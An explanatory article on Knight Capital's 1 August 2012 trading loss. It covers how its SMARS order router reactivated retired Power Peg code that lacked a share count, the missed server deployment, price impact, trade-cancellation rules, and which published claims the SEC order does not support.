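# Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss: automation without a model of its own losses

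## Knight Capital, its order router and the morning of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Group was an American securities firm based in Jersey City, New Jersey. When the US stock market opened on 1 August 2012, the software that Knight used to send stock orders to exchanges began sending orders that nobody at the firm had intended. This went on for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million on the stocks it bought and sold in that time. Eleven months later it merged with another trading firm, GETCO. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, investigated. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is the main public account of what went wrong.

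### What Knight did for a living

Knight was a broker-dealer, meaning it acted as both a broker and a dealer. Under the legal definitions in the SEC's *Broker-Dealer Registration*, a broker carries out transactions for the account of others, while a dealer buys and sells for its own account. A dealer therefore bears the loss if the price of what it has bought falls before it can sell.

Much of Knight's dealing was market making. A market maker "stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock" at prices it publishes, according to the SEC's *Market Maker*. The bid is the highest price it will pay, and the ask, or offer, is the lowest price it will accept. Market makers earn their money on the difference, called the spread, as the SEC's *Spread* explains. If the bid is $10.00 and the ask is $10.02, a market maker that buys 100 shares from one customer at the bid and sells them to another at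 the ask makes $2. Anyone else who buys 100 shares at the ask and immediately sells them at the bid loses $2, so trading back and forth this way loses money even when prices don't change.

Until the next customer arrives, the market maker has a position in the stock. A firm that owns shares is long and gains if the price rises. A firm that has sold shares it does not own, usually after borrowing them, is short. It has to buy them back later, and makes a profit if the price has dropped by then or a loss if it has risen (*Stock Purchases and Sales*). A firm can be long in some stocks and short in others at the same time, as Knight was by the end of its 45 minutes.

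Market making brought in $704 million of Knight Capital Group's $1.4 billion of revenue in 2011 and earned $256 million before tax, according to the firm's annual *Form 10-K* for 2012. Its other businesses lost money overall. Automated models did the vast majority of the market making. Many of the orders came from the brokers that small investors use, and Knight paid those brokers for them, as Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* reported at the time. Knight could fill such an order from its own account or send it to an exchange.

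The SEC found that in 2011 and 2012 Knight's trading, for itself and for customers, generally made up about ten percent of all trading in listed US stocks. SMARS, the automated router that failed, generally accounted for about one percent or more of all trading in those stocks, so it may have carried about a tenth of Knight's trading.

### How a router fills an order

An order router is software that determines how to split an order and where to send the pieces. Brokers need one because a US stock trades on many exchanges and other venues, and any one venue may not have enough shares on offer. The router receives a parent order, which *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) defines by a stock, a direction (buy or sell), a start and end time, and a total quantity. The smaller orders that the router sends out are called child orders, and a completed trade is called an execution.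 A child order can produce no executions, one, or several if the shares come from more than one seller.

Brokers often divide order execution into two layers, as *A Stochastic LQR Model for Child Order Placement in Algorithmic Trading* (2020) describes. The upper layer slices a large order over time, for example into five-minute intervals. The lower layer places each slice, and its router spreads the orders across venues. Knight's router, SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the firm's trading platform and sent one or more child orders to outside venues, depending on how many shares were available there.

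Suppose that a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and that the router tries three exchanges.

| Child order | Shares executed | Total so far | Still to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shares to exchange A | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 300 shares to exchange B | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| 300 shares to exchange C | 100 (the other 200 lapse) | 800 | 200 |
| 200 shares to exchange A | 200 | 1,000 | 0 |

The router sends the first three child orders together. It can work out the size of the last one only after the executions have come back, and when the right-hand column reaches zero it stops. With Q for the quantity of the parent order and e₁, e₂ and so on for the shares executed so far, the quantity left is

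R = Q − (e₁ + e₂ + …)

and the router may send child orders only while R is above zero. It also has to allow for child orders that are still open, because they may yet trade. *Optimal order placement in limit order markets* (2012) considers a trader who sends the full quantity to every exchange at once, to be surer of getting it. The price of that tactic is the risk of buying several times too much.

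An order router ordinarily uses information about executed trades to decide how to split orders among venues, as well as when to stop. It has no advance information on how many shares a venue has available, and *Optimal split of orders across liquidity pools* (2009) derives a method for adjusting each split based on the results of earlier ones.

Large numbers of child orders are also ordinary. Beason and Wahal (2020) studied a big provider of trading algorithms and found that 2.3 million parent orders generated 300 million child orders, about 130 for each parent. The child orders had a face value of $2.1 trillion, while the clients had wanted to trade $675 billion. A router can properly send out three times what the customer asked for, because many child orders lapse and it replaces them. If it executes more shares than the parent order specified, however, something has gone wrong.

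### The Retail Liquidity Program

Knight changed SMARS in the summer of 2012 because the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to start the Retail Liquidity Program, which would change how it handled small investors' orders. Firms such as Knight had drawn much of this business away from the exchange, and the program was meant to win some of it back. About 15 percent of trades took place away from the NYSE in 2009, according to Fortune, and by 2012 about a third of trades in NYSE-listed shares did.

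The SEC (2012) described how the program would work when it approved it as a one-year pilot. Certain trading firms could place hidden orders on the exchange, priced at least a tenth of a cent per share better than the best public bid or offer. The exchange would announce that such an order existed, but not its price or size. Approved brokers could then send orders from small investors to trade against it. Those orders had to come from a natural person, not a trading algorithm, and any part that did not trade immediately would be cancelled. If the best public offer was $10.02, a small investor might buy at $10.019 and save a dollar on 1,000 shares.

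The program targeted Knight's own business, but Knight's customers wanted access to it, and providing that access required new software. NYSE's *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012), a notice of 17 July, listed what firms had to support. An order from a small investor now needed one of three new codes in its routing field, depending on whether it could trade only with the hidden orders, with other orders on the exchange as well, or also on other markets. Reports on completed trades also contained new values.

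The exchange's technical specifications dated from January, but in February the SEC opened proceedings on whether to reject the program. It did not approve the program until 3 July, less than a month before the start on Wednesday, 1 August. Knight began installing its new code on the SMARS servers on Friday, 27 July.

### The 45 minutes

Trading opened at 9:30 on 1 August. Of the small investors' orders that Knight received for the new program, 212 triggered retired code still present in SMARS. That code had no working count of the shares already bought or sold. The SEC found that SMARS sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes, resulting in over 4 million executions and trades of more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. The next day, Knight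 Capital Group (2012) announced a loss of about $440 million, a figure that later rose above $460 million.

Those totals average nearly 19,000 executions and almost 1.9 million shares for each parent order, and the parent orders were all small ones from retail customers. Trades were executed at about 1,500 a second. But the average execution was only about 100 shares, so anyone looking at a single trade would have seen nothing odd.

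The number of orders is less certain than the number of trades. The SEC (2013) reported more than 4 million orders in its press release on the case, but its formal order refers to "millions" of orders and 4 million executions. A child order can produce several executions or none, so the number of executions does not establish the number of orders. It is safer to follow the formal order, which leaves the exact number of child orders open.

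Knight agreed to the SEC's order as a settlement, paid a $12 million penalty, and neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them. A firm's failure to dispute such findings in public doesn't mean much either, because for more than fifty years the SEC would settle only with parties that promised not to deny its allegations, a policy it dropped in May 2026 (SEC, 2026). The SEC wrote the order to establish that Knight had broken the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have risk controls on the orders they send to markets. That is probably why the document covers missing controls at length and has little on what individual employees saw and did. Its account of the sequence of technical events is specific and remains the best evidence available.

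### Three things a trading system can keep track of

An automated trader can record how much of an order is done, what the firm holds, and what the firm has gained or lost. These records can give very different measures of the same error. If a faulty router buys 50,000 shares for the customer who wanted 1,000, paying the ask of $10.02 while the bid stays at $10.00, the record of the order's progress shows fifty times the right quantity. The record of positions shows 49,000 unwanted shares, bought for about $491,000. The record of profit and loss, with those shares valued at the bid, shows a loss of $980.

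A firm has reason to track progress on each order, its position, and its profit and loss. Progress is by far the most sensitive to this fault. It shows the error at share 1,001, when the firm's position is still trivial and its loss is two cents. But it can't catch a clerk typing 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, because the router will fill the wrong order perfectly. A position limit can catch that. Only profit and loss shows the fault in a program that keeps buying at the ask and selling at the bid, since the program may complete every order and finish with no position while losing the spread each time.

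A firm's records affect its trading only if something connects them to the sending of orders. This can be a pre-trade check, an automatic test that each order must pass before it leaves the firm, or a kill switch, a command or rule that stops a system from sending more orders. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), written two months after the accident, listed a kill switch among the controls that might have contained Knight's loss, along with limits on positions, losses, and the number of orders a firm can send in a given time. Each limit makes further orders depend on a number that a firm could otherwise merely display on a screen.

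A person can also provide the connection, by watching the screen and shutting the system off. But at that morning's rate, each minute spent working out what the screen meant allowed about 89,000 more executions. Automatic connections also need to be fast. Exchanges send firms reports of their completed trades, and the Chicago Fed found that some arrived within microseconds and others hours later or at the end of the day. A limit that depends on the slower reports would stop the orders too late.

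One part of Knight's order-handling system recorded that the 212 parent orders were complete, and the unwanted shares accumulated in an account that senior staff could see, but neither record was connected to SMARS. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight did have an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies of one trading group from trading when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, according to a footnote in the SEC's 2013 order.

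## How retired code came to run and could not tell that an order was filled

The code that sent the unintended orders belonged to Power Peg, an old function of SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight disabled the function's count of shares without noticing. In July 2012, it reused Power Peg's activation flag, then missed one server when it installed the replacement. The SEC traced this history step by step but published much less about why people at Knight made these choices, and unofficial accounts have since supplied details of uneven quality.

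### Power Peg loses its count

As Power Peg's child orders traded, code that the SEC calls the cumulative quantity function added up the shares. When the total reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped sending child orders. The public record doesn't establish what Knight used Power Peg for.

In 2003 Knight retired Power Peg but chose to leave the code on its production servers, the machines that handled live orders. The code remained "callable", meaning that another part of the program could still start it. Old systems often contain a lot of this "dead code", because removing it takes work and may break something else, while leaving it seems harmless. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an undated account that draws partly on insiders and is second- or third-hand by its own description, reports that Knight had moved its users off Power Peg and blocked the function by default in the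 programs that fed SMARS, but left the server code alone because it was deeply entangled with the rest.

Two years later Knight moved the cumulative quantity function earlier in the SMARS code sequence so that another application could use the share count. The SEC found that this inadvertently disabled the count in Power Peg, and that Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Knight had no written protocol for accessing unused code on its production servers, such as a rule requiring a retest afterwards.

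Knight's code has never been public, so exactly how the move broke the count is unknown. The count may have started running before Power Peg sent any child orders, instead of after each execution, in which case it would always have found zero shares filled. A fault like this need not produce an error message, because every line of the program still runs. Nobody would have come across it in daily work either, because nobody was using Power Peg.

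*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a more damaging account, in which Knight had automated tests for Power Peg, saw them begin to fail during the 2005 changes, and deleted them because the function was out of use. If that is right, the tests caught the fault seven years before the accident. But no other source supports this account, and the SEC found only that Knight did not retest the code.

### One flag with two meanings

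In 2012 Knight's developers needed a way to mark orders for the New York Stock Exchange's new Retail Liquidity Program. They reused the flag (a value set to "yes" or "no") that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to replace Power Peg with the new code, so that "yes" would start only the new code. But on a server that still had the old code, "yes" would start Power Peg.

Knight's flag was probably a field in each order, as the SEC's phrase "orders sent with the repurposed flag" suggests. Retellings often call it a feature flag, which usually means a setting that turns a function on or off for a whole server. Martin Barry made this distinction in a reader comment on Doug Seven's *Knightmare* (2014), a widely read retelling by a software specialist who had no part in the events. Barry explained that the difference matters because an operator can switch off a server setting, but Knight would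 have had to change the systems that produced the orders to switch off a field in them.

The reused flag also explains why the eighth server accepted the orders. They were valid under both the old and new code, and only the meaning of one field had changed. An out-of-date server would probably have ignored or rejected a new flag, since it would have had no code for it. It is uncertain why the developers didn't create one. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight had packed its flags into a fixed number of bits to save time, and no unused bits were left. This is plausible for software built for speed, but no better source supports it.

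### The missed server

Knight installed the new code in stages, on a few servers each day from 27 July. Staging normally limits the damage from faulty new code, because the fault shows up on a few machines before it can affect them all. Knight's new code worked, but the old code was dangerous, and staging could not reveal this because the orders that could trigger the old code would not arrive until the exchange's program opened on 1 August.

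A Knight technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when installing the new code. No second technician reviewed the work, and the SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a review. Knight also had no written procedures for developing or installing SMARS code, although other groups at the firm had them for their own systems. Nobody realised that the eighth server lacked the new code and still contained Power Peg.

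According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Knight tested the new program by sending a limited number of orders through one live server. The test passed because that server had the new code, so it did not catch the problem.

The press reported the missed installation long before the SEC's order. In 2012, INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the new system worked but that Knight had not installed it on every platform.

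Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". When orders arrived, the seven updated servers processed them correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. During the crisis, Knight removed the new code from those seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too. The SEC counted 212 parent orders processed by Power Peg but did not break the total down by server.

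### The loop with and without its count

The pseudo-code below is a reconstruction from the SEC's description, not Knight's own code, and it assumes child orders of 100 shares. Brittle Stack's *One missed server and a $460 million trading loss* (2026), a simulation of the same morning, also separates findings from assumptions, labelling every number as one or the other.

With its count working, Power Peg would have run roughly like this:

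```
RECONSTRUCTION: with the count

filled = 0
remaining = ordered - filled
while remaining > 0:
    send a child order for up to 100 shares
    filled = filled + shares executed
    remaining = ordered - filled
```

After the change in 2005, it behaved as if the last two lines were missing:

```
RECONSTRUCTION: without the count

filled = 0
remaining = ordered - filled
while remaining > 0:
    send a child order for up to 100 shares
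```

The second version still has the stopping condition, but nothing inside the loop can make it true. Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and the market fills each child order in full.

| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Remaining, with the count | Remaining, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 500 | 0, loop ends | 500 |
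| 6 | 600 | | 500 |
| 18,900 | 1,890,000 | | 500 |

The count ends the loop after five child orders. Without it, the sum of the executions in the formula R = Q − (e₁ + e₂ + …) stays at zero and R stays equal to Q, so the program keeps sending child orders under the same conditions as the first until somebody shuts it down or cuts it off from the market.

The 212 parent orders averaged about 18,900 executions of 99 shares, close to the last row of the table. The overall rate of about 1,480 executions a second is only about seven a second per parent order if all of them ran for the full 45 minutes. At that pace, the 500-share order would have been filled in less than a second.

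These averages are based on rounded totals and don't show any differences between orders. The SEC described the parent orders only as small retail orders and did not publish their sizes, so the true excess is unknown. If all 212 had been for 500 shares, customers would have wanted 106,000 shares in total, while SMARS traded more than 397 million.

George Michaels, a former technologist at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, guessed the mechanism that August. He suggested in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* (2012) that the algorithm had failed to register its fills and kept trading when it should have shut off. He compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps pouring water until the place floods.

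Another part of Knight's order-handling system already had the information that SMARS lacked about whether an order was filled. A message to SMARS that the order was complete would have ended the loop, provided that SMARS acted on it. The SEC did not identify which part of the system had this information, or how soon after each order was filled the information became available there.

Even when it worked, the count tracked only the number of shares, not what Knight had paid for them or what they were now worth. It would have stopped a 500-share order at 500 shares whether the stock cost $10 or $100, so it limited losses only indirectly, by limiting quantity. At $10 a share, Power Peg could have spent at most $5,000 on that order with the count working. Without the count, Power Peg had no such ceiling, and Knight had never given it a separate limit on spending or losses.

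### Which mistake mattered most

Accounts of the accident disagree about where the main fault lies. Doug Seven blames the manual installation of software. He argues that people make mistakes when they follow instructions, and that an automated installation would have avoided this one. He calls the survival of the dead code a mystery, but beside the point. One reader replied that it was exactly the point, because unused code also goes untested.

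Varma (2013), in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, took a view closer to that reader's, counting three failures and calling the missed server "perhaps least egregious". Varma thought the biggest was the 2005 change, because a firm should test any code it leaves in a system, even code it no longer uses.

The SEC's account supports Varma on why the disaster was so large. Had the count still worked, the eighth server would have run the wrong function, bought or sold the right number of shares for each customer, and stopped. Some customers might have missed the better prices that the new program offered, but the fault would probably have been cheap, if embarrassing. The accident happened on 1 August because the installation missed a server, but it produced millions of trades because the count was missing.

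Doug Seven is right that a correct installation would have prevented the loss, and the SEC concluded that a double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted it. But a double-check protects against only one bad installation. Repairing the count of filled shares in 2005 would have made any later activation of Power Peg far less dangerous, whatever caused it, and deleting the code in 2003 would have made activation impossible.

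Allspaw (2013), in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, warned readers not to treat the SEC's document as a post-mortem, the review in which engineers try to explain how an accident came about. The warning applies most strongly to people's reasons for acting as they did. The SEC listed the procedures that Knight lacked, and it is easy to say afterwards that each would have helped. But the SEC largely did not explain why reusing an old flag or working without a reviewer seemed acceptable at the time.

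### Claims that the SEC's order does not support

According to the SEC, Power Peg was an order-filling function that could no longer stop. Many retellings instead describe it as test code that Knight built to lose money by buying at the ask and selling at the bid, which would mean it was working as designed when it lost money.

Explanations of the accident appeared before the name Power Peg became public. The day after the accident, Knight said only that the problem came from newly installed trading software (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, New York Times). On 3 August, The Register (2012) described Knight's software as buying at the ask and instantly selling at the bid, over and over, in stocks such as the electric utility Exelon. Nanex, a market-data firm that had studied the trades, then theorized that Knight had accidentally released the software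 it used in its laboratory to test its market-making programs.

A writer at the financial blog ZeroHedge, under the pen name Durden, reprinted Nanex's argument, which begins "We believe". International Business Times also reported it as a belief. *Accidental Deployment* (2012), a blog post dated 7 August, quotes the argument.

Better information came a week later, when Bloomberg News reported, citing two unnamed people briefed on the matter, that Knight had inadvertently reactivated an old set of software. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software*, posted on 14 August, quoted the Wall Street Journal on an "older trading system" that had gone live. Neither report called it test software, nor did the SEC when it described Power Peg in October 2013.

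The two stories had merged by 2017. Lynch (2017), in *The Worst Computer Bugs in History*, wrote that Power Peg "was designed to buy a stock at its ask price" and sell it again at the bid, and that it was used to push up prices in a test environment. Lynch lists as sources The Register's article, a ZeroHedge post about Nanex's analysis, and the SEC's order. The first two describe the buying and selling, and the third gives the name, so Lynch could have combined them. Voss has since repeated the claim that Power Peg was a test routine.

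The SEC's findings fit the claim poorly. A function that counts shares towards a parent order and stops when the order is complete looks like a tool for filling orders. And if the program had promptly sold whatever it bought, Knight would have ended the morning with only small positions, but it held billions of dollars of long positions and nearly as much in short ones. Nanex may still have been right about the pattern it saw in some stocks. If one customer wanted to buy Exelon and another to sell it, two Power Peg loops could have run at once, one always buying and the other always selling.

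*The Knight Capital Disaster* describes Power Peg differently, as an order type for market makers working by hand. The order held a price, and SMARS renewed it each time it was filled, until the market maker cancelled it or the total reached a very large number. This description fits the name, since to peg a stock is to hold its price in place, and is consistent with an order that keeps renewing itself once the count is gone. It is more plausible than the test-code story, but the only evidence for it is one second-hand account.

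That account is also the earliest known source for the claim that a script caused the missed installation. In this version, Knight officially installed SMARS by hand, but its operations staff had written a script to do the copying. One machine was down for maintenance and refused the script's connection over SSH, a standard tool for logging in to another computer. The script skipped that machine, updated the others and reported success. The account mentions a company takeover in 2017, so it appeared at least five years after the event.

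Borrill (2026), in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, states as fact that the script failed and cites the SEC's press release, in which the SEC wrote only that Knight had "incorrectly deployed new code". A script failure doesn't necessarily contradict the SEC's finding that a technician failed to copy the code, since the technician could have relied on a faulty script. But Borrill's account is wrong or doubtful on details that the SEC established. It gives SMARS ten servers instead of eight, and describes a single installation on 27 July instead of one spread over several days.

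If the script did exist, it would weaken the usual lesson of the story. Doug Seven's remedy was to automate the installation, but Knight would already have automated the copying, with a script that silently skipped a server. It would have lacked a check that all eight servers held the same code.

Bad.Technology's *Knight Capital Loses $440 Million in 45 Minutes From Misdeployed Trading Algorithm* wrongly states that the new software reached eight of nine servers. The SEC found that it reached seven of eight. The source of the error is unclear, but somebody may have misread "the eighth server" as an additional server, beyond eight that had been updated.

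The Bloomberg News report also included a claim that the old software multiplied trades by one thousand. This misdescribes the mechanism, because the loop had no multiplier and the excess depended on how long Knight left it running. The figure is not absurd as a measure of the result, however. Power Peg traded about 1.87 million shares for each parent order, which would be a thousandfold excess if the customers' orders averaged 1,870 shares.

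## How the unwanted trades became a loss of about $460 million

A firm that buys shares by mistake can resell them, so it loses only the difference between what it paid and what it can sell them for. Power Peg left Knight with billions of dollars of stock that it had bought too high, and with short positions of nearly the same size that it had sold too low. The bid-ask spread caused a little of the loss. Much more came from Knight's own orders moving prices, and from the terms on which it had to close the positions.

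### How Knight's orders moved prices

If Knight had given up one cent a share to the spread on the 397 million shares it traded, it would have lost about $4 million. It actually lost about $1.16 a share, so most of the loss must have come from something other than an ordinary spread.

The unwanted trades lost money mainly through price impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. Suppose that sellers are offering 300 shares of a stock at $10.02, another 500 at $10.03 and 800 more at $10.05. A router that keeps sending child orders for 100 shares fills the first three at $10.02, the next five at $10.03 and the ninth at $10.05. New sellers arrive, but they can see that somebody is buying at any price, so they ask for more. A customer's order for 500 shares would have been filled before the price rose much, but Power Peg kept sending orders.

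When the buying stops, the price tends to fall back, because nothing about the company has changed. The firm now owns shares that it bought for more than anyone else will pay. If it sells them quickly, its selling pushes the price down further, possibly below where it started. A short position also loses money, because the firm's selling pushes the price down, and once the price recovers, the firm has to buy the shares back for more than it received.

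The SEC found 75 stocks in which Knight made up more than 20 percent of the trading volume and contributed to a price move of more than five percent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than ten percent. The remaining 79 stocks missed at least one of the lower thresholds. Early lists of affected stocks included big companies such as General Electric and Citigroup (Mondo Visione, *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*). Some of these may have been among the 79, since it takes a great deal of buying to move the price of a heavily traded stock. At the other extreme, shares of Wizzard Software, a small company, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

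### Long and short by the same amount

Knight held $3.5 billion in long positions and $3.15 billion in short positions, for a gross position of $6.65 billion, or about $43 million per stock on average. The net position, long minus short, was only $350 million. The average position in one stock was more than twenty times the $2 million limit Knight had set for the entire account that held these positions.

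Knight's long and short positions were similar in size, which limited its exposure to moves in the whole market but not to its own price impact. If every stock had dropped by one percent, gains on the short positions would have offset most of the losses on the long ones, leaving a loss of about $3.5 million. But Knight had pushed up the prices of the stocks it was long in and pushed down the prices of those it was short in, so it would lose money on both sides if prices returned to normal.

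The gross position was very large for Knight. A month earlier, Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) had reported $1.5 billion in equity (what the firm would have left after paying its debts) and $365 million in cash. Knight normally owned about $1.6 billion of stocks and was short about $1.3 billion. In less than an hour, the accident added more than twice the usual amount to both its long and short positions.

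### A paper profit that turns into a loss

While a firm is buying, its own price impact can make a bad position look good. The following model illustrates this effect but doesn't estimate it for any of the stocks Knight traded. It assumes that each share bought raises the price by the same small amount, k, that the price doesn't fall back while the buying continues, and that there is no spread and no other news.

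The price starts at p. After the firm has bought N shares, it has risen in a straight line to p + kN. The average price paid is halfway between the two, p + kN/2, so the firm has spent

pN + kN²/2

If the firm values all its shares at the current price, as firms normally do, they are worth

N(p + kN) = pN + kN²

The difference is a paper profit of kN²/2. If the price then returns to p, the shares are worth pN, and the firm has lost kN²/2.

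Take a stock that starts at $20 and rises by one dollar for every million shares bought.

| Shares bought | Current price | Average cost | Paper profit at the current price | Loss if the price returns to $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $20.50 | $20.25 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $21.00 | $20.50 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1,500,000 | $21.50 | $20.75 | $1,125,000 | $1,125,000 |
| 2,000,000 | $22.00 | $21.00 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

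The paper profit exists because all the shares are valued at the price of the last ones bought, which are the most expensive. Whenever each purchase raises the price, the latest price is above the average cost, even if the price doesn't rise in a straight line. Short selling produces the same kind of paper profit when each sale lowers the price, since the latest price is then below the average price received.

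Prices in real markets usually start to fall back before the buying ends. If a fraction r of the rise remains when someone checks the screen, the profit shown is (r − ½)kN². For the firm in the last row of the table, the screen shows a $2 million profit if the whole rise remains, zero if half remains, and a loss if less than half remains. In all three cases, the firm has spent $42 million on shares it never wanted.

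A running profit figure at Knight could therefore have looked harmless while the damage grew, and a loss limit based on current prices might have triggered late. Whether this happened is unknown. The SEC described what senior staff could see of the firm's positions that morning but did not mention a profit figure.

In the model, selling the shares can also add to the loss. If the price has already returned to $20 when the firm starts to sell, and selling moves the price as much as buying did, the firm gets an average of only $19 a share. It receives $38 million for shares that cost $42 million, which doubles the loss to $4 million.

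Knight's average position was about as large as the one in the last row. Its loss was about 7 percent of its gross position, or $3 million a stock. That is between the $2 million the model firm loses if it can sell everything at $20 and the $4 million it loses if its selling pushes the price down. The comparison is rough, because the ten percent price rise is invented and actual moves ranged from small to extreme. But it suggests that price impact of the size the SEC found, both when Knight built its positions and when it closed them, is enough to explain the loss.

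### The Exelon pattern

The best-known analysis of the trades, by Eric Hunsader of the price-feed company Nanex, points to a different way of losing money. Nanex's software raised alarms on hundreds of stocks as soon as the market opened. Martens (2012) reported the next day that Hunsader had found several stocks with more than 100 trades a second. In the stocks he charted, almost all the trades seemed to alternate between buying at the ask and selling at the bid. In Exelon, each such pair would have lost about 15 cents a share, and the pattern repeated 40 times a second.

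Hunsader called this a very efficient way of burning money. If each trade was for 100 shares, Nanex's figures imply a loss of $600 a second in Exelon, or about $1.6 million over the full 45 minutes.

However, it cannot have been the main cause of the loss. Knight traded 397 million shares, enough for at most 198.5 million pairs of one share bought and one sold. Even if Knight had lost 15 cents on every pair in every stock, the total would have been about $30 million, less than a fifteenth of the actual loss.

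The size of Knight's remaining positions implies that much of its trading added to those positions instead of cancelling out. The proportion depends on the share prices, which the SEC did not publish. If the remaining shares were worth $33.50 on average, they would have made up half of all the shares traded, and a good deal of the buying and selling could have cancelled out. If they averaged $16.75, every trade must have added to a position.

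Two Power Peg loops, one buying and one selling, could have produced the alternating trades in some stocks, but not in most. Power Peg processed 212 parent orders in 154 stocks, so at most 58 stocks had more than one parent order. In the other stocks, of which there were at least 96, the loop that the SEC described could trade in only one direction.

It is also possible that some of the alternating trades weren't Knight's. A public price feed shows the price, size and time of a trade but not who made it. If Power Peg was buying at the ask while other firms sold at the bid, the recorded prices would alternate in much the same way. Nanex saw the trades within moments and measured them carefully, but it had to infer who made them.

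### Why most of the trades stood

Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). An exchange can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous". The buyer then returns the shares and the seller returns the money.

The New York Stock Exchange reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled some trades in six. It cancelled only trades at prices 30 percent or more above or below the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). For Wizzard, Mondo Visione listed the cut-off as $4.68. If Knight had bought Wizzard shares at $14, the trade would have been cancelled, but it had to keep any it had bought at $4.60, about a dollar above the opening price.

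Exchanges and regulators had set the 30 percent threshold in advance. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and exchanges afterwards cancelled trades more than 60 percent away from earlier prices. Traders could not have known that cutoff beforehand, so the SEC (2010) approved new rules that September to make the thresholds clear in advance. When an event affected between five and 20 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10 percent away from a reference price, typically the last sale before the disruption. When it affected more than 20, they would cancel trades at least 30 percent away. Tighter limits applied to stocks in which a sharp price move had triggered a trading pause.

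The rules also limited the exchange's discretion to depart from the numerical thresholds after a system malfunction, according to a January notice in the Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012). That notice extended the limits only to 31 July, the day before Knight's accident, but the exchange's use of the 30 percent threshold on 1 August suggests that they were still in force.

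Knight's error had affected too many stocks to qualify for the 10 percent threshold, which would have let it cancel at least some of its trades in the stocks that moved most. Power Peg also traded in small steps that each raised the price slightly, so most of the cost came from trades well below the 30 percent threshold.

Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the result that autumn, saying there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistake across the market (quoted in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*). The case for the result is that cancelling trades could have hurt whoever was on the other side. A dealer who sold shares to Knight at $10.50 may have bought replacements elsewhere at $10.40. Cancelling only the first trade would leave that dealer with shares it didn't want, through no fault of its own. The case against is that some of Knight's trading partners made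 money from an obvious malfunction, and Martens cites unnamed sources who said trading desks had profited from it. The SEC found that some traders had received better prices because of Knight's orders and others worse ones. Sorting out who deserved which prices would have taken a long time, and Knight had to pay for its purchases within three days.

### Selling out

Selling its positions gradually would have reduced Knight's price impact, but the firm could not wait. Brokers must keep a minimum of readily available capital in proportion to their positions, and the SEC found that the accident caused Knight significant problems with this requirement. Other traders also knew by then that Knight needed to close a large position, so they could adjust their prices.

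Knight sold most of the position to the investment bank Goldman Sachs, apparently on the same day, according to *the Knight Capital Group (KCG) end game*, a post on the investor's blog Practical Stock Investing. In such a deal, the bank buys the shares at once for less than the market price. It has the capital to sell them slowly, but carries the risk that they fall in the meantime. To close its short positions, Knight would instead have paid more than the market price. Each percentage point of discount or premium on the gross position would have cost Knight about $66 million.

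The size of the discount isn't publicly established. The Markets Are Open's *All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012) repeated a CNBC report, based on unidentified sources, that Goldman had charged Knight $440 million for the transaction. That is almost certainly misleading, because $440 million was Knight's whole loss, the difference between what it had paid for the shares and what it got back. Knight would have lost some of that whoever bought the shares, because it had paid inflated prices for them. Goldman declined to comment to InvestmentNews for *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers*.

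By the time Knight announced its loss on 2 August, it had closed the entire position. Popper wrote in that day's New York Times that the losses appeared to have come from selling overvalued shares back into the market. This is probably right for the 80 stocks Knight had bought, but it leaves out the 74 Knight had sold short.

### Three figures for one loss

Different accounts put the loss at $440 million, $457.6 million or more than $460 million, and all three amounts can be traced to Knight's own figures.

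The day after the accident, Knight estimated its loss at about $440 million before tax. Knight Capital Group's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, reissued a few days later, called the loss "realized", meaning that Knight had closed the position and later share prices could not change the loss. In October, Knight raised its figure for the trading losses to $457.6 million and put the total cost of the accident, including related expenses, at $461.1 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. The extra $17.6 million in trading losses was probably a correction to the first estimate, since Knight no longer held the shares.

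The SEC wrote in one paragraph of its order that Knight had lost "over $460 million" from the positions and in another that it had realised a loss of $460 million on them. The first figure matches the total cost. The second could be rounded from either the total cost or $457.6 million, the most exact figure for the loss from the trades alone.

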